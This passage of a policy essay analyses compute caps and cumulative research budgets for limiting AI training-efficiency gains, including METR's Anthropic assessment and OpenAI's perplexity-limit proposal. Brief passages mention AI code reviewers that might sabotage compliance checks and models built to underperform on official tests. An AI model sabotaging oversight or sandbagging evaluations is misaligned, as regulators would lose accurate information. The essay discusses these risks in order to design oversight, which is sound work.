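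Their other argument is that the risk from a given level of capability can change. Societies may learn to defend themselves, or experience may show that models above the threshold are less dangerous than regulators feared. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore sets only an upper limit on how quickly the threshold should fall. A change in risk is a good reason to revise E, but it doesn't affect A. The formula usefully separates the two, so engineers can estimate how much methods have improved while governments decide how much effective compute to allow.

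The EU AI Act tells the European Commission to update its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler point out that the two have different effects. Cheaper chips let more people afford a given number of operations, but they do not change how capable a model those operations produce, so they leave A unchanged as long as the agency measures it in operations.

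Even counting operations requires defining them carefully. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit floating-point operations, so read literally, it would miss most of the training of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which used 8-bit arithmetic. Heim and Koessler recommend writing just "operations".

### Adding up reported gains

The agency can estimate A(t) by keeping a ledger. Laboratories report each gain, the agency adds the logarithm of that gain to a running total, and A(t) is the exponential of the total. A ledger is cheap and quick to keep, and everyone can see from it which result lowered the cap and by how much.

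The ledger's errors can be large in both directions. Suppose laboratories report twenty results of 1.1x. Multiplying them gives an A of 6.7 and a cap of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But techniques often overlap, so their combined gain can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. If the shortfall were proportionally the same, in log terms, as for the MIT team's full set of changes, the true total would be about 3.6x and the right cap 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers would lose almost half of the compute they were entitled to use.

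The correction depends on which experiment is used to estimate the overlap. If the twenty results overlapped as much as the MIT team's four transformer improvements, the true total would be 1.5x. If they overlapped as little as the techniques that Sanderson and colleagues tested, it would be between 5.6x and 6.3x. The agency can avoid this problem by having each laboratory measure its gain on top of the latest permitted recipe, but researchers usually compare with whatever baseline suits their paper, and many could not run the latest recipe at a useful scale.

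The opposite error comes from gains too small to report. Fifty improvements of 1.02x make training 2.7x as efficient, yet each could go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by 3%, and that the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1%. A 1.02x gain then lowers the loss by less than 0.09%, and a laboratory would need about twenty runs of each version to detect it reliably. If none of the fifty entered the ledger, the cap would stay at 10^24 FLOP while the effective compute of a run at the cap rose to 2.7 × 10^24.

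If both errors occurred together, with the twenty overlapping results and the fifty invisible ones, the true total might be about 9.7x while the ledger total was 6.7x. The errors would partly cancel, but the agency could not tell by how much. Laboratories would also have a reason to understate their gains, since a large entry would lower the cap for everyone, including themselves.

### Retraining the best known recipe

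The agency can instead test the gains together. Every year or every few months, it assembles the most efficient recipe it can from permitted methods, trains a model with it, and measures how much less compute the recipe needs than the reference recipe. Small gains are easier to measure in combination. In the example above, the fifty gains together lower the loss by about 4%, which is enough to detect with a single run of each recipe. The agency also doesn't have to correct for overlaps between gains, because it measures their combined effect directly.

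The test takes a lot of compute if the agency has to keep training the reference recipe until it matches ever better models. The agency can avoid much of this computation by fixing the target score. It trains the reference recipe once with 10^24 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s about twelve days, and records the score. In later tests, it looks for the least compute the newest recipe needs to reach that score, and that amount becomes the new cap.

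Each of these runs is smaller than the last as methods improve, although finding the right amount of compute takes several attempts. The agency would have to keep the test text secret, since a later model trained on it would score too well and make A look too high.

The table compares the two methods in four cases. In the last case, the gain comes from switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, measured at two sizes with the MIT team's formula.

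| Case | True gain | Ledger | Periodic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty reported gains of 1.1x that overlap | 3.6x | 6.7x | 3.6x |
| Fifty gains of 1.02x that nobody reports separately, in public code | 2.7x | 1x | 2.7x |
| A secret 3x method | 3x | 1x | 1x |
| A gain of 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP that grows to 3.4x at 10^22 | 3.4x at 10^22 | 1.2x, if the authors tested at 10^20 | 1.2x at 10^20, 3.4x at 10^22 |

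The figures for the periodic test assume that the agency's engineers get the most out of every method. To do that, they would have to choose compatible techniques and tune them, which is the work that makes companies' engineers valuable. If they tuned a recipe poorly, the agency would underestimate A and leave the cap too high. Progress might also come in bursts between tests, so an agency could use a ledger to make quick provisional cuts to the cap and correct the ledger after each test.

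Another drawback of the test is that, unlike the ledger, it requires the agency to build the best permitted recipe in the world, and so to do the assembly that a splitter would otherwise leave to others. If the recipe leaked, anyone with a hidden cluster could use it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A test at the full size of the cap would measure gains at the scale that matters, as long as nobody may train above it. The difficulty is choosing which techniques to include in the recipe. An agency with hundreds of published techniques to consider would screen them in small experiments first, which would remove compute-dependent methods such as sparse attention.

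The agency could instead test each technique at several sizes and extrapolate, but this could underestimate the gain at larger sizes. For example, by the MIT team's formula, the gain from the change in scaling rules was about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8x at 10^21, so it grew by half when compute grew tenfold. If the agency assumed the same growth for the next tenfold increase, it would predict 2.7x at 10^22, but the formula gives 3.4x.

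However, researchers also need large experiments to discover such gains. Scher points out that anyone who wants to confirm a compute-dependent idea needs more chips and is therefore easier to detect. Under a compute cap, small hidden groups would find it hardest to develop the gains that a small-scale test is likely to miss.

### Why Heim and Koessler advise against effective compute

Heim and Koessler considered effective compute as a replacement for training compute and recommended that regulators not use it for now. Effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to calculate it. If regulators use loss, they learn little more about danger than they would from training compute. Benchmarks are closer to what people do with models, but scores can jump suddenly as models grow, and they depend on how the tester writes prompts. Researchers also disagree about whether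 to measure a model straight after pretraining or after later refinements, which can bring large gains with little compute.

Heim and Koessler also had practical objections. A developer knows a model's training compute before training starts, but its effective compute only afterwards. A company could design its model to do badly on the official test while keeping the abilities the test was meant to find. Outsiders may need confidential information to check the figure, and publishing the figure could reveal how far a company's methods had advanced and intensify the race between companies. Heim and Koessler concluded that effective compute was best used inside companies, for instance to decide when a model has improved enough to need new safety tests.

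A falling cap avoids some of these problems because the same A(t) applies to every developer. A developer would only have to count its operations and compare them with C(t), which it could do before starting. Nobody would need to work out the effective compute of each model. A developer would also gain nothing by making its model score badly, unless the agency used that model to estimate A(t).

The rule is simple, but it assumes that every developer uses the best known methods. When A is 10, a university group that still uses the reference recipe gets a tenth of the effective compute that E is meant to allow, and a company with a secret method three times as efficient as the best known ones gets three times the intended amount.

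The other objections apply to the agency's estimate instead of to each model. Someone still has to choose the performance measure, and that choice can decide whether a method like DeepSeek's multi-token prediction counts as a large gain or almost none. Heim and Koessler hoped that researchers would agree on a standard basket of benchmarks, so that effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Epoch AI has since combined many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, though no government uses it to set a legal limit.

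Heim and Koessler also suggest a safety buffer for improvements made after the main training run. They cite estimates that such improvements can be worth a 5x to 20x increase in training compute, and propose setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future ones. A budget would do this by counting only pretraining gains in A and lowering E to 10^23. The buffer would last until post-training had improved by more than 10x, and reasoning models alone may have been worth about that much.

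### Looking for secret gains

The ledger and the test cannot include a method known only inside a laboratory. Several of the 28 ways to verify research restrictions in Scher's catalogue could help an agency find such methods, although he wrote it for a ban, not a budget. He groups the 28 ways by target: covert projects, declared organisations that could plausibly do restricted research, known chips, and the spread of dangerous models and knowledge.

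For declared organisations, he suggests that AI systems review all research code and experiment logs and report only findings relevant to compliance. Under a budget, these systems could send the agency an estimate of each new gain while keeping the method confidential. Pre-publication reviews could do the same for papers. The difficulties he lists include ensuring that every review happens and that the reviewing AI is competent and does not sabotage the process.

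Reviewing training code on monitored clusters becomes more useful under a budget, because reviewers who find an unfamiliar method could add it to the agency's own recipe and measure its contribution instead of simply rejecting the run. Improvements in training data are harder to handle. Scher suggests rules on the amount of AI-generated text, which inspectors could check with detection software, but he notes that methods for proving which data a developer used are not ready. A code review would miss data that inspectors cannot identify, and that data would still raise the capability of a run.

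His proposal to test finished models for unexplained capability gains amounts to a third way of estimating efficiency. The agency finds how much compute the reference recipe would need to match a model's score, then divides this by the developer's declared compute. Suppose A is officially 3.6, so the cap is 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a developer declares a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model scores as well as the reference recipe would with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, its implied efficiency is 10x. Known methods account for 3.6x of that, leaving a factor of 2.8 unexplained.

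The leftover could come from a secret method, better data, undeclared compute or practice on the test questions, so it would justify an investigation but prove nothing by itself. An agency would probably also have to ignore small discrepancies, so a laboratory with a secret advantage of 1.3x might never attract attention.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A project that uses only its own hidden chips escapes all these checks and can still build on everything that others publish. If A is 10 and the project has a private method worth another 3x, its effective compute is 30 times the compute it actually uses. A cap on A would at least limit the gain from lawful research.

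### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, made it clearer how hard it is to measure a total from outside. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how quickly the company was improving its models and how much of the speed came from using AI in its own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The assessment covered a single company and depended on its cooperation.

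METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x. The main evidence in METR's public report was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

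Benchmark scores improve with more compute as well as with better methods, but a budget needs only the improvement from methods. A doubled pace of benchmark progress is therefore not an estimate of A(t). METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. If compute kept contributing at its old rate, progress from methods and data must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress did.

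Small differences in the pace of improvement also become large differences in a budget, because gains compound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that methods had been improving 3x a year and sped up by the same factor as overall progress. The table shows the effect on a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP.

| Speed-up in the pace of progress | Efficiency gain per year | Cap after one year |
|---|---|---|
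| 1.3x | 4.2x | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2x | 9x | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3x | 27x | 3.7 × 10^22 |

METR would not have found any of the three speed-ups surprising, yet the highest cap is more than six times the lowest. An agency would have to decide which error it preferred, because the lowest cap would probably take compute away from lawful developers and the highest might let them exceed E several times over.

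Some of the uncertainty came from choosing what to compare. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analysis was done, and was 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's reservations, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A budget would face similar disputes over its performance measure and reference date, with much more at stake.

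METR also had evidence that an agency testing only released models would not have. Anthropic had reported a 1.7x speed-up when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to data from models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three such models finished training between July and October. Under a budget, such improvements would lower the cap only once someone outside the company knew about them.

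A company's own reports may not close that gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, but acknowledged in the confidential version that the overall speed-up might exceed 2x. METR used numbers in the confidential version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97x for one indicator.

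In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic published these estimates voluntarily. A developer would have a stronger reason to choose a lower estimate if a higher one reduced the compute it could lawfully use.

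The public can't check most of this. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which is close to the data a budget would need, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

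Heim and Koessler worried about the same thing in 2024, and an agency running a budget would face the same problem. Publishing the methods behind its estimate of A would help people with hidden clusters, but if it published only the number, governments would have to lower their caps based on evidence they had not seen. MIRI's draft assumes that the United States and China do not trust each other and allows each to verify compliance independently. Each would probably insist on running its own test, and both would then have the most efficient training recipe that anyone had lawfully assembled.

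## Who may use the budget and what happens when it is spent

An agency that can estimate A, the total gain since the reference date, still has to decide whose results may add to it. Suppose it uses the combined version of the budget, with a fixed compute cap of 10^23 FLOP and a ban on results that would push A above 10. After some years, it has permitted one 3x gain, one 2x gain and 25 gains of 1.02x, which together bring A to 9.84. If a graduate student then finds another 1.02x improvement, publishing it would raise A to 10.04 and break the limit.

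| Results | Log gain | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One 3x gain | 1.10 | 47.7% |
| One 2x gain | 0.69 | 30.1% |
| Twenty-five 1.02x gains | 0.50 | 21.5% |
| Room left | 0.016 | 0.7% |
| The student's 1.02x gain | 0.020 | 0.9% |

The student's result is the same size as 25 others that the agency allowed, and a year earlier nobody would have objected to it. The agency could refuse it, take back some of the budget that larger results used, or lower the compute cap.

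### The student, the earlier results or the compute cap

The main argument for refusing the student is that the other results are already public, so the student's is the only one the agency can still stop. The earlier researchers also relied on the agency's permission. Under any limit, someone has to be the first one refused. If the agency makes an exception for one 1.02x result, the next student will ask for the same, and 35 such exceptions would double A to about 20.

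But if the 3x result had arrived last, the agency would have refused it and approved the student's. The 3x result used almost half the budget, more than fifty times what the student needs, so it seems unfair that the shortage affects only the student.

It would therefore be fairer to take room in the budget back from the larger results, but the agency can't make people forget a published method. If it banned the 3x method from monitored data centres, lawful developers would lose two thirds of their efficiency, while anyone with a hidden cluster would keep the method. Researchers would also see that the agency can withdraw a permission, which would make them less willing to report results. The agency can only limit how much of the budget large results take before it approves them.

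Lowering the compute cap has little effect on developers in this case. When A is 10.04, the cap has to fall by only 0.4%, to 9.96 × 10^22 FLOP, to keep effective compute at 10^24. A developer loses 0.4% of its effective compute only if it ignores the student's method. Hidden projects gain a little. Before the student publishes, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need about 74 days to match a 10^24 FLOP run of the reference recipe. They would need about 73 days afterwards, and 37 days after 35 such results.

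The agency is also unlikely to know A this precisely. METR spent eleven weeks inside one company and could not rule out either 1.3x or 3x for the change in the company's pace. If the agency's best estimate is 9.84, the true figure might be 8 or 12, and then it couldn't tell whether the student's result is the one that crosses the limit. For a single result of this size, I would put the burden on the compute cap, but the agency then needs some other way to stop large gains from using up the room.

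### Ways to share the budget

None of the draft agreements described so far includes a research budget, so their drafters have not had to decide how to share one. Governments ration other permissions in several ways, and using any of them for a research budget would change what researchers do.

Under a first-come, first-served rule, the agency approves every result until the budget is spent. A company that had kept a 3x method private could submit it on the first day and take almost half the budget. Researchers would hurry to submit results that they had tested only at small scale, because they might lose their place during a year of careful checking. The race would probably be milder than one between fishing boats, because a fish belongs to whoever catches it, while researchers who lost this race would miss the credit but could still use the published method. If companies could keep approved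 methods private, though, the winner would also gain an advantage over its rivals, and the race would be more intense.

National quotas would suit governments that distrust each other, because each could use its share as it liked. The shares have to multiply to the total, so two countries with equal quotas would get 3.2x each, and ten would get 1.26x each. But quotas would reward secrecy, because methods spread across borders and each government would benefit if the others published while it kept its own results secret. Quotas could also count the same gain twice. If laboratories in two countries independently find the same 2x method, counting it against both quotas uses up 4x of the total for a 2x gain. The agency can avoid this only by comparing methods that both governments may want to hide.

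An auction would give room in the budget to the highest bidders, who are unlikely to be students. A 1.02x gain saves a company that spends $100 million a year on training about $2 million a year. Companies would pay much less for room to publish a gain, because competitors could then use the gain for free, so an auction would favour methods that stay private. Hoarding matters less here than in most markets. If a company buys room and never uses it, A stays lower, as the government wanted. A charity that favours slower progress could even buy room to leave it empty. But a company with a lead might buy room to keep its rivals from catching up.

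A reserve sets aside part of the budget for safety research or for work on particular applications. A fifth of the budget in log terms is 1.58x, enough for 23 gains of 1.02x each. The purpose of the research doesn't change the effect of the gain. If a team working on medical images finds a better optimizer, developers of general-purpose models can use it too. Laboratories would also have a reason to describe ordinary capabilities research as safety research. A reserve for small results from anyone would avoid arguments about purpose. A large laboratory could split a gain into pieces small enough to qualify, but the reserve would still add at most 1.58x in total.

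With case-by-case review, officials weigh the benefit of each result against how much of the budget it uses. They could refuse the 3x gain early, when plenty of the budget was left, and approve the student. Review favours applicants who can afford lawyers and who know the reviewers, and researchers who expect a refusal may not apply at all. The agency would also collect refused methods, some very valuable, and would have to protect them from theft.

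### Increments in US air pollution law

The United States has run a budget of this kind for air quality since 1977. Congress wanted to stop places with clean air from becoming as polluted as the national limits allowed. The U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality* sets maximum increases in pollution above a baseline, which regulators call increments. For sulphur dioxide, the annual average may rise by 2 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas, 20 in most other places and 40 in areas with the loosest classification. Total pollution may never exceed the national limits, even if some of the increment remains.

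Before building a large new plant, a company must show that its emissions will not cause or contribute to a breach of the increment, counting other companies' increases along with its own. Suppose that in an ordinary area, plants built since the baseline date have already added 19 micrograms of sulphur dioxide. The next plant can add 1, and the one after that can add nothing unless somebody else cuts emissions. These provisions do not divide the increment among companies, so early applicants can use up most of it.

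The law also lets a state's governor leave some pollution out of the count, such as construction dust and increases from new sources outside the country. This is fair to local companies, which can't control foreign factories. An AI agency would likewise have to decide whether to count gains from countries outside the agreement. If it left them out, they wouldn't use up the budget of researchers inside the agreement, but A would no longer describe what developers can achieve, and the compute cap would be too high.

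Small sources caused the most trouble. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set "significant impact levels" for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. A plant whose own effect fell below the level did not have to study the combined effect of all sources. EPA (2013) describes the levels as screening tools that applicants used to show they would not cause or contribute to a violation. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the rule before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

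The Sierra Club's example is very similar to the student's case. The national limit for fine particles was 35 micrograms per cubic metre over 24 hours, and the significance level was 1.2. A plant that added 1 microgram in an area already at 35 would break the limit, yet the rule exempted it from the combined study. Any number of such plants could do the same. EPA conceded that the text was flawed. It had meant to let local officials demand the study when they saw a problem, but the rule didn't give them that discretion. At EPA's request, the court struck down the automatic exemption. It declined to decide whether every exemption of this type is unlawful, since EPA might write a better one.

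An industry group argued that the exemption was harmless because a state would have to correct any breach afterwards by revising its pollution plan. Lowering the compute cap after the student publishes follows the same idea. The D.C. Circuit rejected the group's argument because Congress had required proof before construction. Since that objection came from the statute, an AI law could allow the total to be corrected afterwards, but legislators would need to say so expressly.

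The court struck down a second exemption, which excused small sources from collecting up to a year of air measurements before applying. EPA had no authority to grant it, because Congress had made the duty to measure "extraordinarily rigid". The judges added that officials can't know how close an area is to its limit until someone measures the air, and that a small source may cause a breach even if its own effect is too small to measure accurately. Similarly, a 1.02x efficiency gain may cause a breach even if it disappears in the random variation between training runs.

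US agencies can sometimes exempt trivial cases without express permission from Congress. The D.C. Circuit held in 1979 that they may do so when regulating would bring "a gain of trivial or no value", but not when it would bring a real benefit that the agency thinks is too expensive. By that test, whether a 1.02x result is trivial would depend on how much of the budget remains. An agency could exempt such results from review while A was 2, as long as it still counted them in the total.

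### How the NRC tracks small risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses looser limits that tighten as total risk rises. Owners of nuclear plants sometimes want to change their licences, for example to test certain valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how much extra risk NRC staff will normally accept. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which a reactor's core is damaged.

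| Increase from the proposed change, per reactor per year | Normal treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^-6 | NRC considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | NRC considers the change only if the total is below 10^-4 |
| More than 10^-5 | NRC would not normally consider the change |

The limits for accidents that release a lot of radiation early are ten times lower. On its own, the first row would let risk build up, since a hundred changes just under 10^-6 each would add almost 10^-4. The NRC therefore asks owners to track the combined effect. A plant's risk model should already include its past changes, and the owner should list any that it doesn't yet cover. When the figures approach the limits, the owner also has to address the trend, the benefit of the change and whether a smaller increase in risk would achieve the same thing.

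The staff don't apply the limits mechanically. The guide describes the lines between the categories as "intentionally blurry", because risk models are approximate. An AI agency using this approach would give the student a closer review when A is near 10, instead of an automatic refusal. The NRC also chose to keep a margin above the minimum acceptable protection, because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep appearing. If an AI agency set its limit with a similar margin, exceeding it by 0.4% would not be an emergency.

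The analogy is weakest on who bears the burden when the budget is used up. Regulatory Guide 1.174 is voluntary guidance about one plant at a time. The owner who wants the latest change usually made the earlier ones too, and can offset the added risk by improving safety elsewhere in the plant. The student made none of the earlier gains and has no way to reduce A. Because training methods stay known, A can't fall the way pollution can when a factory closes.

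### Responsibility for a contribution too small to matter

The student could object that publishing a 1.02x gain does no harm. Philosophers have argued about similar defences since Derek Parfit described the harmless torturers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a version in which a thousand people each control one switch on a machine wired to a victim. Each switch increases the current so little that the victim can't feel the difference. When 778 people have flipped their switches, the victim is in considerable pain, but would feel the same with 777. Everyone can therefore claim that their switch made no difference. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) calls this the inefficacy argument, which holds that if one act doesn't change the outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from it.

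Kagan thinks most such cases are misdescribed. In many of them, most acts do nothing, but one act triggers a large harm. His example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so each purchase adds one bird to the butcher's orders on average. More generally, if n people act and one of them triggers a total harm B, each person's expected share of the harm is B/n. When the total harm exceeds the total benefit, each act does more expected harm than good.

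This argument also applies to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a run becomes dangerous at some unknown level of effective compute between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, with every doubling in that range equally likely to contain the danger point. If the compute cap stays where it is, a 1.02x gain has about a 0.3% chance of taking a run at the cap past that point, and a 3x gain has about a 16% chance. If the harm would be catastrophic, even 0.3% matters. On Kagan's reasoning, a government can therefore have grounds to forbid a result that would almost certainly be harmless.

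But by the same reasoning, the last result has no special importance. Each of the 25 earlier 1.02x gains carried the same 0.3% risk, and the 3x gain carried about 55 times as much. Kagan imagines a light at the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. A running total of 9.84 is like that light only for the legal limit, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Kagan's argument is therefore a stronger reason to have refused the 3x result than to refuse the student.

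Kagan admits that the argument from triggers doesn't cover cases like the torturers, in which no single switch causes any pain the victim can feel. According to Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024), Kagan then argues that every case of collective harm has a threshold that a single act might cross. Julia Nefsky disagrees, and in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) she summarises her 2011 reply as showing that in some cases one person's act has no chance of making a difference. In her view, appealing to duties of fairness doesn't help, because theories based on them must still explain why the act isn't pointless.

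Philosophers disagree about how much Nefsky's reply to Kagan establishes. *What Is the Point of Helping?* treats it as decisive and calls Kagan's approach untenable. Gunnemyr thinks she found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion is wrong. Nefsky doesn't conclude that people may do as they like. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, she argues that an act can help even if it makes no difference to the outcome. If she is right, a student who withholds a result may be helping to keep the total down even though withholding it changes nothing.

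Nefsky's objection seems weaker for AI research than for torture. Pain matters because somebody feels it, so a difference that nobody could feel may not matter. A model's capabilities do not depend on whether anyone notices them change, so a 2% improvement could determine whether a hidden project succeeds even if it is too small for any test to detect.

A government can make a rule without settling the dispute. Kagan considers judging rules by what would happen if everyone followed them, but sets the idea aside because he wants to judge individual acts by their own consequences. Legislators have to choose rules for everyone, so they can reasonably compare a world where anyone may publish a 1.02x gain with one where nobody may, even if Nefsky is right about each publication. The dispute matters more for punishment. If the student's act had no chance of causing harm, a prison sentence for causing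 harm would be hard to defend, while an order to delay publication would need much less justification.

Kagan also rejects giving each person an equal share of the blame, using an example from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting each rescuer with five lives would wrongly excuse the fifth for not saving someone else. If a budget charges each result its log gain, reading that charge as a measure of harm would be a similar mistake. The charge works better as a way to set how much of the budget each result uses, because the charges add up to the total and the 3x result uses 55 times as much as the student's.

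### Who bears the cost

Critics could object that a cumulative rule most burdens people who publish small gains. The agency finds a published result at once but may never learn of a company's private method, so published work uses up the budget the agency tracks. Verifying a small gain also takes repeated training runs, which are expensive and easier for a company to afford than for a student. And if the agency approves large results first, small ones are more likely to arrive after the budget is spent.

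One reply is that the agency can let everybody publish and lower the compute cap instead. The lower cap then restricts developers who train near it, though those who adopt the new methods keep the same effective compute. At first, the change would not affect a university group that trains at a thousandth of the cap.

Lowering the cap to offset drift protects researchers only until the cap reaches the size of their runs, and how long that takes depends on the speed of drift. In the later years of the NanoGPT speedrun, small improvements added up to about 2x a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^23 FLOP would fall to 10^20, the size of the university group's runs, in about ten years. At the 1.05x a year that the MIT team estimated for small changes to the transformer, the same fall would take about 140 years.

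The agency could also review only larger gains. Gains below, say, 1.05x would need no approval, but the periodic test would count them and lower the cap. A laboratory could still split a 3x gain into 56 pieces of 1.02x and publish them all without review, but the cap would then fall to a third of its level. Lawful developers would gain nothing, while a hidden project would get the full 3x.

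## Limits on the level models reach or on research inputs

A cumulative budget still requires an agency to estimate how much all the permitted research has improved training. Governments could avoid that estimate with a level limit or an input limit. A level limit caps how capable a trained model may be, regardless of how its developer achieved that. An input limit caps the resources a company spends on making its models more capable, whatever the research finds. Researchers proposed a version of each in November 2026.

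### A limit on how well models predict text

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the level models reach. He wants AI developers to agree on "common limits" that none will cross until researchers can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

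OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. But Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also left open who would verify the milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

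The limit would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A language model reads a text token by token and gives a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averages these logarithms over the whole text and reverses the sign:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability given to the actual next token

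This equals the model's loss on that text, and perplexity is its exponential. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions.

OpenAI's main test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet refined further. The table gives Pachocki's figures and the 0.819 that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, reported for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on the same test. The third column is calculated from the second and shows the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

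| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| An OpenAI model tested on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
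| Models that OpenAI expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that he can't predict |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore favors limiting the score itself instead of a list of dangerous abilities, since developers may not be testing for the next one. But the evidence linking scores to abilities comes from a few OpenAI models, which also improved in other ways between releases. The figures suggest that crossing 0.70 could matter, but they can't show that 0.70 is a safer place to stop than 0.72.

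### Why the division of a gain makes no difference

Suppose developers agree not to train models with a loss below 0.70, and the best model's loss is 0.76. If each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by 3%, the illustrative rate used in earlier sections, a developer needs about 6.5x more effective compute to reach the limit. It could get this from more chips, one large discovery or 95 separate improvements of 2%. The finished model's loss is 0.70 in every case, so splitting the 6.5x gain into small papers or among independent researchers gives no extra room under the limit.

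The agency wouldn't have to decide which results belong together, keep a ledger or assemble the best permitted recipe. The score includes gains from better training data, which a review of training code can miss. It also includes gains from secret methods, if the developer submits its model for testing. A developer could check the score during training and stop before reaching the limit. The graduate student with a 1.02x improvement could publish it, because the rule applies to models rather than papers.

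The same would be true if AI systems found the gains. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He attributes OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but says that AI has already contributed to the design of the newest models. Applying a per-result threshold would mean judging each of these contributions, while applying a level limit requires only the score of the model that uses them.

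Drift still matters outside monitored data centres. The limit stops lawful developers from using better methods to build more capable models, but as methods improve, smaller and smaller clusters become enough to exceed it, as also happens under a fixed compute cap.

### Different tokenizers and different tests

Within hours, David Manheim (2026) raised the first objection on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit on perplexity per token.

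Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. A second company's tokenizer cuts the same file into 330 tokens. If its model predicts the file equally well, its total loss is also 200, but its average is 0.61 per token. Under a rule prohibiting an average loss below 0.70 per token, the first model would be lawful and the second unlawful, although they are equally good at predicting the file.

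Dividing the total by the length of the file removes the difference. The result is called bits per byte, which *Parameter Golf*, an account of a language-model contest, defines as the sum of −log2 p over all tokens, divided by the number of bytes in the original text. In the example, both models score 0.29. Three OpenAI employees responded to Manheim's objection by saying that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Manheim still objected that good-faith efforts at a common rule shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

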